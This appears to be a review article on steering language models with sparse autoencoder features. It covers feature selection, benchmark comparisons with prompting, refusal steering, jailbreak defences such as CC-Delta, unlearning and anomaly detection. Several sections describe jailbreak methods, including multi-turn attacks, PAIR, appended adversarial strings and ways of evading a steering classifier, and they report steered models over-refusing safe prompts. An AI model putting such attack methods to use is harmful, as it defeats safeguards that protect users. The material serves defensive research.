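| Group | SAE type | Features analysed | Features with one consistent direction |
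|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | all three | 239 | 3 |
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the value-like features had effects that were at least somewhat concentrated in a few directions. Deleting a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activation, but later layers process the result differently in each text. For example, a feature that helps the model copy words should promote "apple" after one prompt and "car" after another.

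Such features can still be essential to a behaviour, even if they don't offer a reliable way to steer it. Deleting nine of the pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

These results come from deleting features at their natural strengths in a single middle layer. Strong amplification might have more uniform effects, especially in late layers, where fewer layers remain to transform the edit. The analysis also assigned no pattern to about two-thirds of the pointer-like features.

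### Choosing groups of features

Some methods steer with a hundred or more features at once. They typically score each feature by how differently it activates on texts with and without the desired behaviour, then use the k highest-scoring features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* argues that this ranking misses useful features. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. They repeated the draw 32 times, and some of the resulting sets beat the ordinary top 100, although a few might have done so by luck.

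Their explanation is that SAEs often split one concept among several features with similar directions, and some of these rank low because they activate less. Their method goes down the ranking and adds each feature's nearest neighbours from a larger pool of candidates until it has k features. It gives neighbours less weight if their directions are less similar to those of the features already chosen.

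They tested this with four ranking rules on three tasks, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on a detoxification task, where the success rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. Similarity between feature directions therefore seems to provide some information that activation statistics don't provide.

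### Testing features on the task itself

The most direct way to find features that steer well is to try steering with each one and judge the result, but this takes too long for a whole dictionary. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* therefore shortlists features first. It aims to make reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, adopt one of five strategies, such as going back to correct a mistake or checking a result by another method.

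The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the last layer of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. They then selected features in two stages:

1. **Logit filter.** They collected words typical of each strategy from reasoning passages that they had identified by hand. A feature passed if at least two of the ten tokens it promoted most were among these keywords, and if it raised the logit of each by more than 0.1. This removed over 99% of the features, leaving 143 for the Llama-based model and 357 for Qwen.
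2. **Trial steering.** They took 50 partly written solutions to competition maths problems and continued each for 512 tokens with and without steering. GPT-4o judged whether the steered version showed the strategy more clearly, and the feature with the highest success rate won.

They evaluated the winners on 200 responses to problems from AIME, a maths competition, and 200 responses to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Three language models voted on whether steering had worked. The table shows success rates averaged over both models and all five strategies.

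| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the logits of the strategy's keywords | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Insert a written instruction during the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Add a steering vector computed from annotated reasoning | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Add the selected SAE feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The logit filter alone also worked better than choosing features by activation. In the Llama-based model, 61% of the features that passed the filter could control a strategy, compared with 33% of an equal number chosen for firing strongly on the keywords. In Qwen, the shares were 52% and 27%.

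The paper takes the features' large lead over keyword boosting as evidence that they encode deeper concepts than the keywords. But after the last layer, the model only converts the activation into logits, so steering there can affect the next token only by changing those logits. A simpler explanation is that a feature shifts the logits of many suitable tokens together, while keyword boosting raises only those of a short list. Part of the features' lead over steering vectors may come from selection, because each feature was chosen over many other candidates in a trial.

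The researchers also tried to correct wrong answers by adding the word "wait" to the end of the model's reasoning and steering what followed. A separately trained router chose the strategy. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this method corrected 33% of the Llama-based model's errors, compared with 21% for "wait" alone and 22% for the steering vector. Across both models and three datasets, its correction rate was on average 7 percentage points higher than that of "wait" alone.

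### Supervision returns

SAE training needs no labelled data, which was a large part of its appeal for steering. But researchers now usually need labels, trials or both to choose a feature that works. The output score is the least demanding of these methods because it needs no texts about the concept. It takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or just over a day for a dictionary of 16,384 features. However, it measures only whether a feature promotes its own list of tokens. Someone still has to decide whether those tokens match the intended behaviour.

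The other methods need more data or testing. Δ Token Confidence requires trial steering to choose a tier, and neighbour-integrated selection requires texts with and without the desired behaviour. The two-stage method for reasoning requires hand-picked passages, trial responses and a language model as judge. Jørgensen and Hansen also use supervised data to label their features.

Researchers could also use their trials to compare several difference-in-means vectors, taken from different layers or sets of texts. A fair comparison should therefore give the simpler methods the same number of attempts as the SAE, as well as the same data. The SAE has to be trained first, but it then provides tens of thousands of directions to try.

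## Does feature steering beat prompting, fine-tuning and other steering vectors?

The first comparisons between features and simpler methods were small and had mixed results. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda used an SAE to break down existing steering vectors into features in an older model, GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature worked better than the original anger vector, but the SAE's reconstruction of a wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* reports a tie between SAE features and supervised features on one narrow task, identifying which person in a sentence receives something. Neither paper covers a wide range of concepts or tests features against prompting.

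### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a large scale, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the machine-written labels that Neuronpedia gives to Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature meant to represent it.

The model has to carry out an ordinary request, such as writing a recipe, while working the concept into its answer. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

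score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose the concept is baseball and the request is for a pancake recipe. A clear recipe that naturally mentions baseball gets three 2s and an overall score of 2. If clumsy writing lowers the fluency rating to 1, the overall score is 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. An excellent recipe that never mentions baseball gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the other two ratings. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is zero, because 1/concept grows without limit as the concept rating approaches zero. An answer that just repeats "baseball" also scores zero, because it ignores the request.

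SAE features averaged 0.165. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for three ratings of 1, so at least five in six answers scored zero, meaning they failed completely on at least one of the three criteria.

For the prompting method, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept. The fine-tuning methods were trained on example answers that contained the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices that add to them. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for each concept and uses it for both steering and detection. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best value for each concept on five requests and scored the method on five others.

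They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
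| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was the best steering method in the table, and its lead grew with model size. It averaged 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE features averaged about 0.16 on both and LoRA fell from 0.64 to 0.59. Current models are much larger and better at following instructions, so prompting would probably lead by even more on them.

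The detection results suggest that many of Neuronpedia's labels were poor. Choosing each feature with labelled texts, instead of trusting its label, raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored about the same (0.914). Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. Linear probes had an even larger gap between detection and steering, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table.

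Difference in means beat SAE features at both tasks, but neither steered well. ReFT-r1, which also adds a single direction to the activations, outperformed them by a much larger margin. Steering along one direction can therefore work reasonably well if the direction is trained for its effect on the model's output.

### Do better labels help?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags, such as "baseball", that people attach to their own posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums on subjects from cooking to law.

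To match features with tags, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted this as a prediction that the post had the tag. They then compared the predictions with the real tags, using a calibrated F1 score:

F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms, FN the number of tagged posts that the feature missed, and π the share of posts with the tag. With c = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which is high only if the feature finds most of the tagged posts and raises few false alarms. Ordinary F1 depends on how common a tag is, so scores for different tags are hard to compare. The factor c corrects for this by adjusting each score as if every tag occurred on the same share of posts, π₀, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001.

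For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have a tag, and a feature correctly identifies 60 of them but raises 20 false alarms. Its ordinary F1 is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40), or 0.67. Here c is about 10, so each false alarm counts ten times and the calibrated score is only 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen think the heavier penalty helps because people often don't tag topics they mention only in passing. The calibrated score favours a higher threshold, which only posts with a lot of material on the topic will reach.

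They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags. For each pair, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 17 or 32, trying 20 strengths on 20 AxBench requests. They always scored the chosen strength on requests they hadn't used to choose it. Layer 17 and four of the forums weren't used to develop the method, so they provide a fairer test.

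On several forums, feature steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It still scored below prompting.

The comparison with LoRA gives the features an advantage, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature. They didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They did test prompting on them, and its score rose too, possibly because the model understands simple tags better than Neuronpedia's labels, so LoRA might also have improved. They also left difference in means out of the new test, although the tagged posts would have been enough to compute it.

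The improvement seems to come mainly from the choice of features and labels, and tuning the strength for each feature probably explains little of it. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more requests to choose the strength, which should make the choice more reliable. But when they tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench.

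The study still shows that AxBench's average is a poor guide to what a well-chosen feature can do. On the concept rating alone, the selected features scored almost as high as prompting, while random features with Neuronpedia labels scored far lower. Simpler labels can't fully explain this, because prompting had the same labels. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so features chosen for detecting a tag often produced its topic too.

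That seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features with labelled texts didn't improve steering. One likely reason is that AxBench required a feature for every concept, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop concepts without a good match. Arad and colleagues' filter had a similar advantage when it raised AxBench scores on the 9B model to about 0.5.

If feature steering gets the concept into the output almost as well as prompting does, it must do worse overall mostly because its outputs are less fluent and follow the request less well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

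The judge is another source of uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were on topic but received a concept rating of zero. In a small trial, students tended to rate answers somewhat higher than the judge did on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

### Suppressing regular expressions

AxBench tests whether a method can add a concept to an answer, but one of the best-known cases in which features beat prompting involved removing something. Benchify, a software company, used a language model to write fuzz tests, which check a program by running it on many generated inputs. The tests were more reliable without regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but the model kept using them.

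Adam Karvonen and colleagues at Tilde Research used SAE features to detect when a model writing tests was about to produce a regular expression and steer it away. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks said that, if the results were right, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that had come up in practice. The company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the tests. The task had so many instructions that changing the prompt to prevent regular expressions made the model break other rules. Feature steering had fewer side effects, probably in part because it changed the activations only when the relevant feature was active. It also worked better than steering with directions from linear probes trained on the researchers' own labelled examples.

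Marks had doubts about both comparisons. He thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with the probes' training data. He also guessed that the advantage over prompting would disappear with larger models, which are better at following long lists of instructions.

The researchers did not test a simpler option. Ordinary software can easily recognise regular expressions, so a program could reject any test that contained one and ask the model for another. Feature steering would be more valuable for behaviour that software can't easily recognise, but its success would then be harder to measure.

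### Steering the output language

Output language is a useful test of steering because software can identify it reliably. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared feature steering with prompting on two tasks in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*. They looked for features that were much more active on one language than on five others, and steered with one feature at a time.

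The first task was to translate an English sentence into a language specified either in the prompt or by steering. Across three models and five languages, the output was in the right language 96.7% of the time with prompting and 92.6% with steering. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, differed much more, averaging 32.1 with prompting and 11.8 with steering. The steered translations were mostly correct, but the model often kept writing after finishing the translation, sometimes producing long strings of repeated digits.

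In the second task, Llama 3.1 8B was given a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Steering did better here. The table shows the share of answers in the right language, with the share that were also correct in brackets.

| Language | Prompt | Feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 36% (27%) | 38% (27%) | 84% (60%) |
| Spanish | 29% (18%) | 80% (44%) | 95% (64%) |
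| Chinese | 20% (13%) | 82% (46%) | 96% (55%) |

The set-up may explain part of the features' lead over prompting. Zwirner and colleagues used a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They also tried only one prompt, but tested three features for each language and picked the best. The large gains from combining the two methods are harder to dismiss, because even a prompt that usually failed by itself made steering much more effective, especially in German.

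Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, found the same reversal between translation and question answering. Their method needs text in only one language. It finds the features that are active on every one of about 100 sentences in that language, then removes those that are also active on random sequences of tokens, which mostly respond to things like punctuation and spacing. Usually fewer than five features remain for each language, and the method combines the strongest into a steering vector.

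They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The translation score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by their BLEU score. The question-answering score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

| Method | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Prompting | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Difference in means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
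| SAE features (LangFIR) | 21.8 | 19.4 |

In the question-answering task, prompting scored lower than giving no language instruction. The prompted models almost always answered in English. Wong and colleagues suspect that the long English passage outweighed the instruction.

Ordinary difference-in-means vectors also overcame this problem and scored almost as well as the SAE features. Wong and colleagues see their method's main advantage as needing less data, since as few as ten sentences in the target language worked about as well as 100. They computed their difference-in-means vectors from translations of the same sentences in several languages. But the formula requires only two groups of texts, so texts that aren't translations of each other, which are easier to collect, might also have worked.

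### Is prompting a fair comparison?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. Wong and colleagues treat prompting as a reference point rather than a competitor. They argue that a prompt works only if the model interprets and follows it, whereas steering changes the activations directly.

The argument for including prompting in the comparison is that anyone who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to. If the aim is to control a model, it doesn't matter that prompting benefits from the model's training, because users benefit from that training too. Prompting also works on models that people can use only through a website or API, while steering needs access to activations. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotated lyrics to a song about the dispute, Christopher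 Potts, who helped create AxBench, similarly complains that Anthropic didn't compare Golden Gate Claude with simple prompting, although the demonstration persuaded much of the field to concentrate on SAEs.

The fair comparison depends on the experiment's purpose. Prompting is the right baseline for a claim that feature steering is a useful product, but it is less relevant to a claim that a feature represents baseball inside the model. A successful prompt shows that the model can write about baseball, but not which part of its activations is responsible. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is more promising for studying what features represent, since amplifying a feature tests whether its label describes something the feature causes.

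In practice, a prompt is also sometimes not enough. A base model may not follow an instruction, and even a chat model may stop following one that is among many others or comes before a long passage in another language. A prompt also offers limited protection against users trying to override it. Marks suggests that steering might remain useful against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, even as models become better at following instructions. The company running the model can apply steering where users can't remove it, though a clever prompt might still weaken its effect.

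These arguments apply equally to steering vectors that don't need an SAE. Potts estimates that the computing power to train Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that training thousands or even millions of small supervised models would be cheaper in many respects. Wu and colleagues have released large dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions, so users can look up a ready-made direction without an SAE. But someone had to choose the concepts in those dictionaries and provide examples of each, which training an SAE doesn't require.

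## What does feature steering do to the rest of the model's behaviour?

AxBench's fluency ratings measure some of the damage from steering, but only in answers that the researchers were trying to change. Steering can also make a model worse at arithmetic or lead it to refuse harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé say a precise edit should preserve fluency and unrelated abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, an edit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests shouldn't stop it from explaining how to kill a Python process. They note that tests of this kind remain limited.

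### Why changing one feature affects others

One cause of side effects is that feature directions can't all be perpendicular, so pushing the activation along one also pushes it along others. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 50 times one of them also moves the activation by 10 along the other.

What matters for the model's behaviour is how later layers respond. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the response to a small edit as

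Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(x) · d_f

The function φ_j(x) gives the strength of feature j in a later layer when the edited activation is x. Its gradient ∇φ_j is the direction in which that strength rises fastest. Steering with feature f moves x along d_f, so it changes every later feature whose gradient has a sizeable component along d_f.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction at the last token with α = 1 and counting how many later features changed noticeably. In GPT-2 small, features whose directions were close to those of many other features disrupted more later features (rank correlation 0.47), but in Llama-3.1-8B the best single predictor of disruption was how strongly a feature's direction directly affects the logits (0.46).

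Another cause is that a clamp acts even on tokens where the concept is irrelevant. For example, clamping a refusal feature pushes the model towards refusing while it is multiplying two numbers, as well as when a user asks how to make a weapon.

Large edits can also produce activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself to work. The paper uses a diffusion model of normal activations to move steered activations back towards the usual range. On the base version of Llama 8B, this gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and staying fluent than SAE steering alone, which suggests that abnormal activations cause part of the damage. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds its theory on the same idea, but it starts by assuming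 that the model's ability falls as activations move further from normal.

### Making a model refuse

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured these costs while trying to make a model safer. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on its sixth layer. They found their feature in three steps:

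1. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.
2. They clamped each feature to 12 and tested the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests.
3. They chose the feature that raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, from about 58% to 97%.

They then ran larger tests with a clamp of 10, meant as a compromise, and a clamp of 12, meant for uses where safety comes first. The table also shows the effect of a written safety instruction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions and build up to a harmful request.

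| Measure | Unsteered | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The feature was much better than the instruction at making the model refuse single unsafe prompts. But with the feature clamped at 12, the model also refused most safe prompts, and its MMLU accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

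The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it got more answers wrong, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and on MMLU the model chose option C far too often. Little of the loss came from the SAE itself. Running the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering lowered its MMLU score by about two points and slightly improved its GSM8K score.

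Amplifying a philosophy feature, which is unrelated to refusal, could reduce accuracy even more than refusal steering did, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering also reduced accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, where one clamp raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 60% to 80% but lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79% to 61%. Steering can also make a model refuse less. In O'Brien and colleagues' first screening of Phi-3 Mini, most of the 52 features lowered refusals of unsafe prompts when clamped, though often only slightly.

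Multiplying the feature by 100 instead of clamping it left accuracy almost unchanged but didn't increase refusals of unsafe prompts on XSTest, a set of simple safe and unsafe requests. Multiplying by 500 cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. Scaling should, in principle, leave tokens unchanged where the feature is inactive, but the researchers scaled the encoder's value before the TopK step removed weak activations, so they also amplified the feature's weak activations in harmless text.

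### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* had already reported mixed results in October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude. It tested 29 features related to social bias and political views in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, steering had relatively little effect on MMLU accuracy between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths use the same units as the earlier demonstration, the Golden Gate Bridge clamp of 10 was well outside that range.

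Even moderate steering had effects you wouldn't expect from the features' labels. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Steering a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 percentage points, while steering a feature about immigration changed it by only 4 points. This may be because some related concepts share directions or occur together in the training data, but the study didn't establish the cause.

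Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy on the bias test held steady. All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so small differences may be noise. In a limited comparison, prompting had side effects similar to those of feature steering.

An average bias score can hide the side effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, which studies steering in general rather than SAE steering, found that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

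### A jailbreak defence with smaller losses

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, obtained better results by choosing features differently. Their method, CC-Delta, works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request by itself and the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak prompt.
2. Compare the average feature strengths on the request's own tokens in the two versions, ignoring the rest of the jailbreak.
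3. Keep the features that shift consistently across many such pairs, and rank them by the size of the typical shift relative to its variation.
4. While the model runs, add the average shift for the top n features, multiplied by a strength α.

The shift is the feature's strength in the plain request minus its strength in the jailbreak, so steering restores activity that the jailbreak suppressed. All of the top 25 features for Llama 3.1 8B were weaker under jailbreaks. Their labels, which included musicians and healthy drinks, were a poor guide to their use, so a search for features labelled "refusal" would have missed them.

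The researchers used 2,020 pairs from five jailbreaks and tested the method on twelve jailbreaks. The table shows safety, with utility in brackets, both out of 100. Safety measures how harmless the answers to jailbreaks are, and utility averages scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For the two steering methods, they chose the settings that gave the highest safety without lowering any of the three utility scores by more than 10 points.

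| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Difference in means | Written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 (74.2) | 63.3 (70.7) | 60.4 (70.5) | 60.1 (74.8) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 (84.4) | 70.5 (80.5) | 70.1 (80.7) | 63.8 (84.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 (84.2) | 74.1 (80.3) | 67.4 (84.2) | 77.3 (84.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 (84.7) | 70.4 (79.5) | 57.3 (80.8) | 64.1 (85.1) |

The features clearly beat the difference in means on Llama and Qwen, but only narrowly on the Gemma models. The other baselines were stronger. A written reminder to behave responsibly barely reduced utility and made Llama safer than CC-Delta did. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to resist harmful changes to its activations, beat CC-Delta on both measures on Qwen, at 79.5 (83.1). On the other three models it gave much more safety but less utility.

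Applying OpenAI's moderation filter to the prompts raised safety to between 79 and 84 on all four models without changing their activations. The comparison assumes the filter has no effect on utility, so it doesn't count any harmless prompts the filter would block. CC-Delta can reach higher safety than the filter, but only by giving up more utility.

CC-Delta beat the difference in means more clearly against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. When each utility loss was limited to 25 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety from 17 to 67, while the difference in means raised it only to 18 and the moderation filter to 36. On Gemma 2 9B, however, CC-Delta reached only 34 and the filter reached 43.

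CC-Delta harms the model's other behaviour less than O'Brien and colleagues' clamp does, partly because it is used to make a smaller improvement in safety. At the 10-point limit, it lowered MMLU by less than 3 points, but safety rose by only 6.5 to 17.1 points. Most of the loss was in instruction following. At full strength, safety rose to about 99, but fluency fell to 20 or less on every model and to zero on two.

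The choice of features also seems to matter. On Llama, results got worse when Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of individual matching tokens, or skipped the test for consistent shifts. When they did both, utility collapsed. They suggest that earlier work used too few features, since CC-Delta often needs tens or hundreds. But adding features doesn't help by itself. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped their two best refusal features together, GSM8K accuracy fell to 8%. CC-Delta instead shifts each feature by its own amount, based on how much jailbreaks normally change it.

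CC-Delta adds the same vector to every token except special ones, such as chat template markers, so it doesn't preserve utility by steering only when necessary. It uses the SAE only to compute this vector in advance.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping everything else. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with WMDP, a benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge as a proxy for dangerous abilities. They looked for features that were common in hazardous biology texts and rare in ordinary text. Whenever one of these features activated, they set it to a negative value.

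Setting a feature to zero wasn't enough to change the model's answer. In one example, a feature for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature at zero, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. When the feature was clamped to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall until the feature was clamped below −30.

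Suppressing 10 to 20 features removed much more knowledge, but with larger side effects. Farrell and colleagues compared this method with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm the model's prediction of ordinary web text less. The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and ageing, so they didn't test whether the model had also lost knowledge of harmless biology.

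It is also unclear how far the method targets knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the chosen feature directions with random ones made unlearning much less effective. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the features may have served only to detect biology questions, and any large disturbance would then have worked. In both models the knowledge remains in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can recover it.

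Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to reduce the side effects by intervening only when a feature's activation exceeds a small threshold. In their most effective version, the intervention changes a different feature, labelled as related to refusal. This reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU left it intact. The SAE method scores slightly higher on the paper's combined measure because the extra forgetting outweighs the extra damage. Under attack, both modified models produced gibberish instead of hazardous answers.

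Researchers are still pursuing the idea. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) both propose SAE-based methods for unlearning.

### Which choices limit the damage?

Steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt is the best-supported way to limit side effects. When O'Brien and colleagues did this with a clamp value of 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of unsafe prompts and only 9.1% of safe ones. Accuracy was 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, so nearly all the losses from steering disappeared. The classifier came from the WildGuard project and also judged the refusals, so it may be less accurate on other prompts. An attacker who fools the classifier also avoids the steering. The edits in the unlearning results were conditional too, but with a less precise trigger they still harmed unrelated answers.

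Lower strength also reduces side effects, as Anthropic's range of −5 to 5 suggests, but may not be enough for the task. Clamping two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini to 4 cut the success rate of attacks that append a computer-generated string to the prompt from 54% to 13%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. But the attackers had optimised those strings against other models or the unsteered model, so the attacks weren't adapted to the defence. Against the PAIR attack, clamping one feature to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%. A clamp of 12 lowered it to 10%, but with all the side effects of that strength.

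Screening features before steering with them can reduce side effects in some models. Duan trained a simple formula to predict which features would steer cleanly, then tested it on new features and texts. Relative to their effect on the output, the top-ranked features in Llama-3.1-8B disturbed about a quarter fewer later features than the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the reduction was only about 4%. These tests used a steering strength of 1, and in GPT-2 small the reduction was weaker at a strength of 2.

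The case for steering fewer tokens is based more on reasoning than on direct tests. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) argues that edits can accumulate over a text and push activations further from normal, which harms fluency and causes repetition. Anthropic's method also changed how the model processed the question, so Anthropic suggests steering only the answer, but it didn't test this. Xie's fading steering strength did better than a constant one on maths problems, although most of the gain came from choosing a good first word.

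## Can feature activity show that an input is unusual?

Anomaly detection is the search for inputs that a model handles unusually. It reads the model's activations without changing them, so it leaves the model's answers the same and avoids the damage that steering can cause. It uses no labelled examples of anomalous inputs. A researcher records the model's activations on inputs known to be normal, then builds a score that rises as a new activation departs from them. The researcher then examines inputs that score above some threshold more closely.

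Training a classifier, such as a linear probe, requires examples of both harmful and harmless inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) point out that new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, so a classifier trained on a fixed set of harmful examples may miss them. An anomaly detector doesn't need harmful examples, but the unusual inputs it flags are often harmless, and it can miss harmful inputs that look ordinary.

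### Three warning signs

An SAE offers three possible signs that an input is unusual. The first is a high number of active features, since an SAE that reconstructs familiar activations from a few features may use more for an unfamiliar one. A TopK SAE can't provide this sign because its number of active features is fixed. The second sign is activity in features that rarely fire on normal text. The third is high reconstruction error, because an unfamiliar activation may contain something the SAE has no feature for.

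Reconstruction error doesn't always rise on new text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tested SAEs on Wikipedia articles, which were not in their training mix of chats and other text, and reported that the reconstructions still preserved most of the models' ability to predict text. That helps to avoid false alarms, but a mild shift in the inputs could go undetected. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studies images, adds that training an SAE to reconstruct its data guarantees nothing about how its features behave on other data.

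The main rival is the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average normal activation, and the matrix Σ describes how much normal activations vary in each direction. A shift of 3 counts as 1 in a direction where normal activations have a standard deviation of 3, and as 6 where their standard deviation is 0.5.

### The energy score

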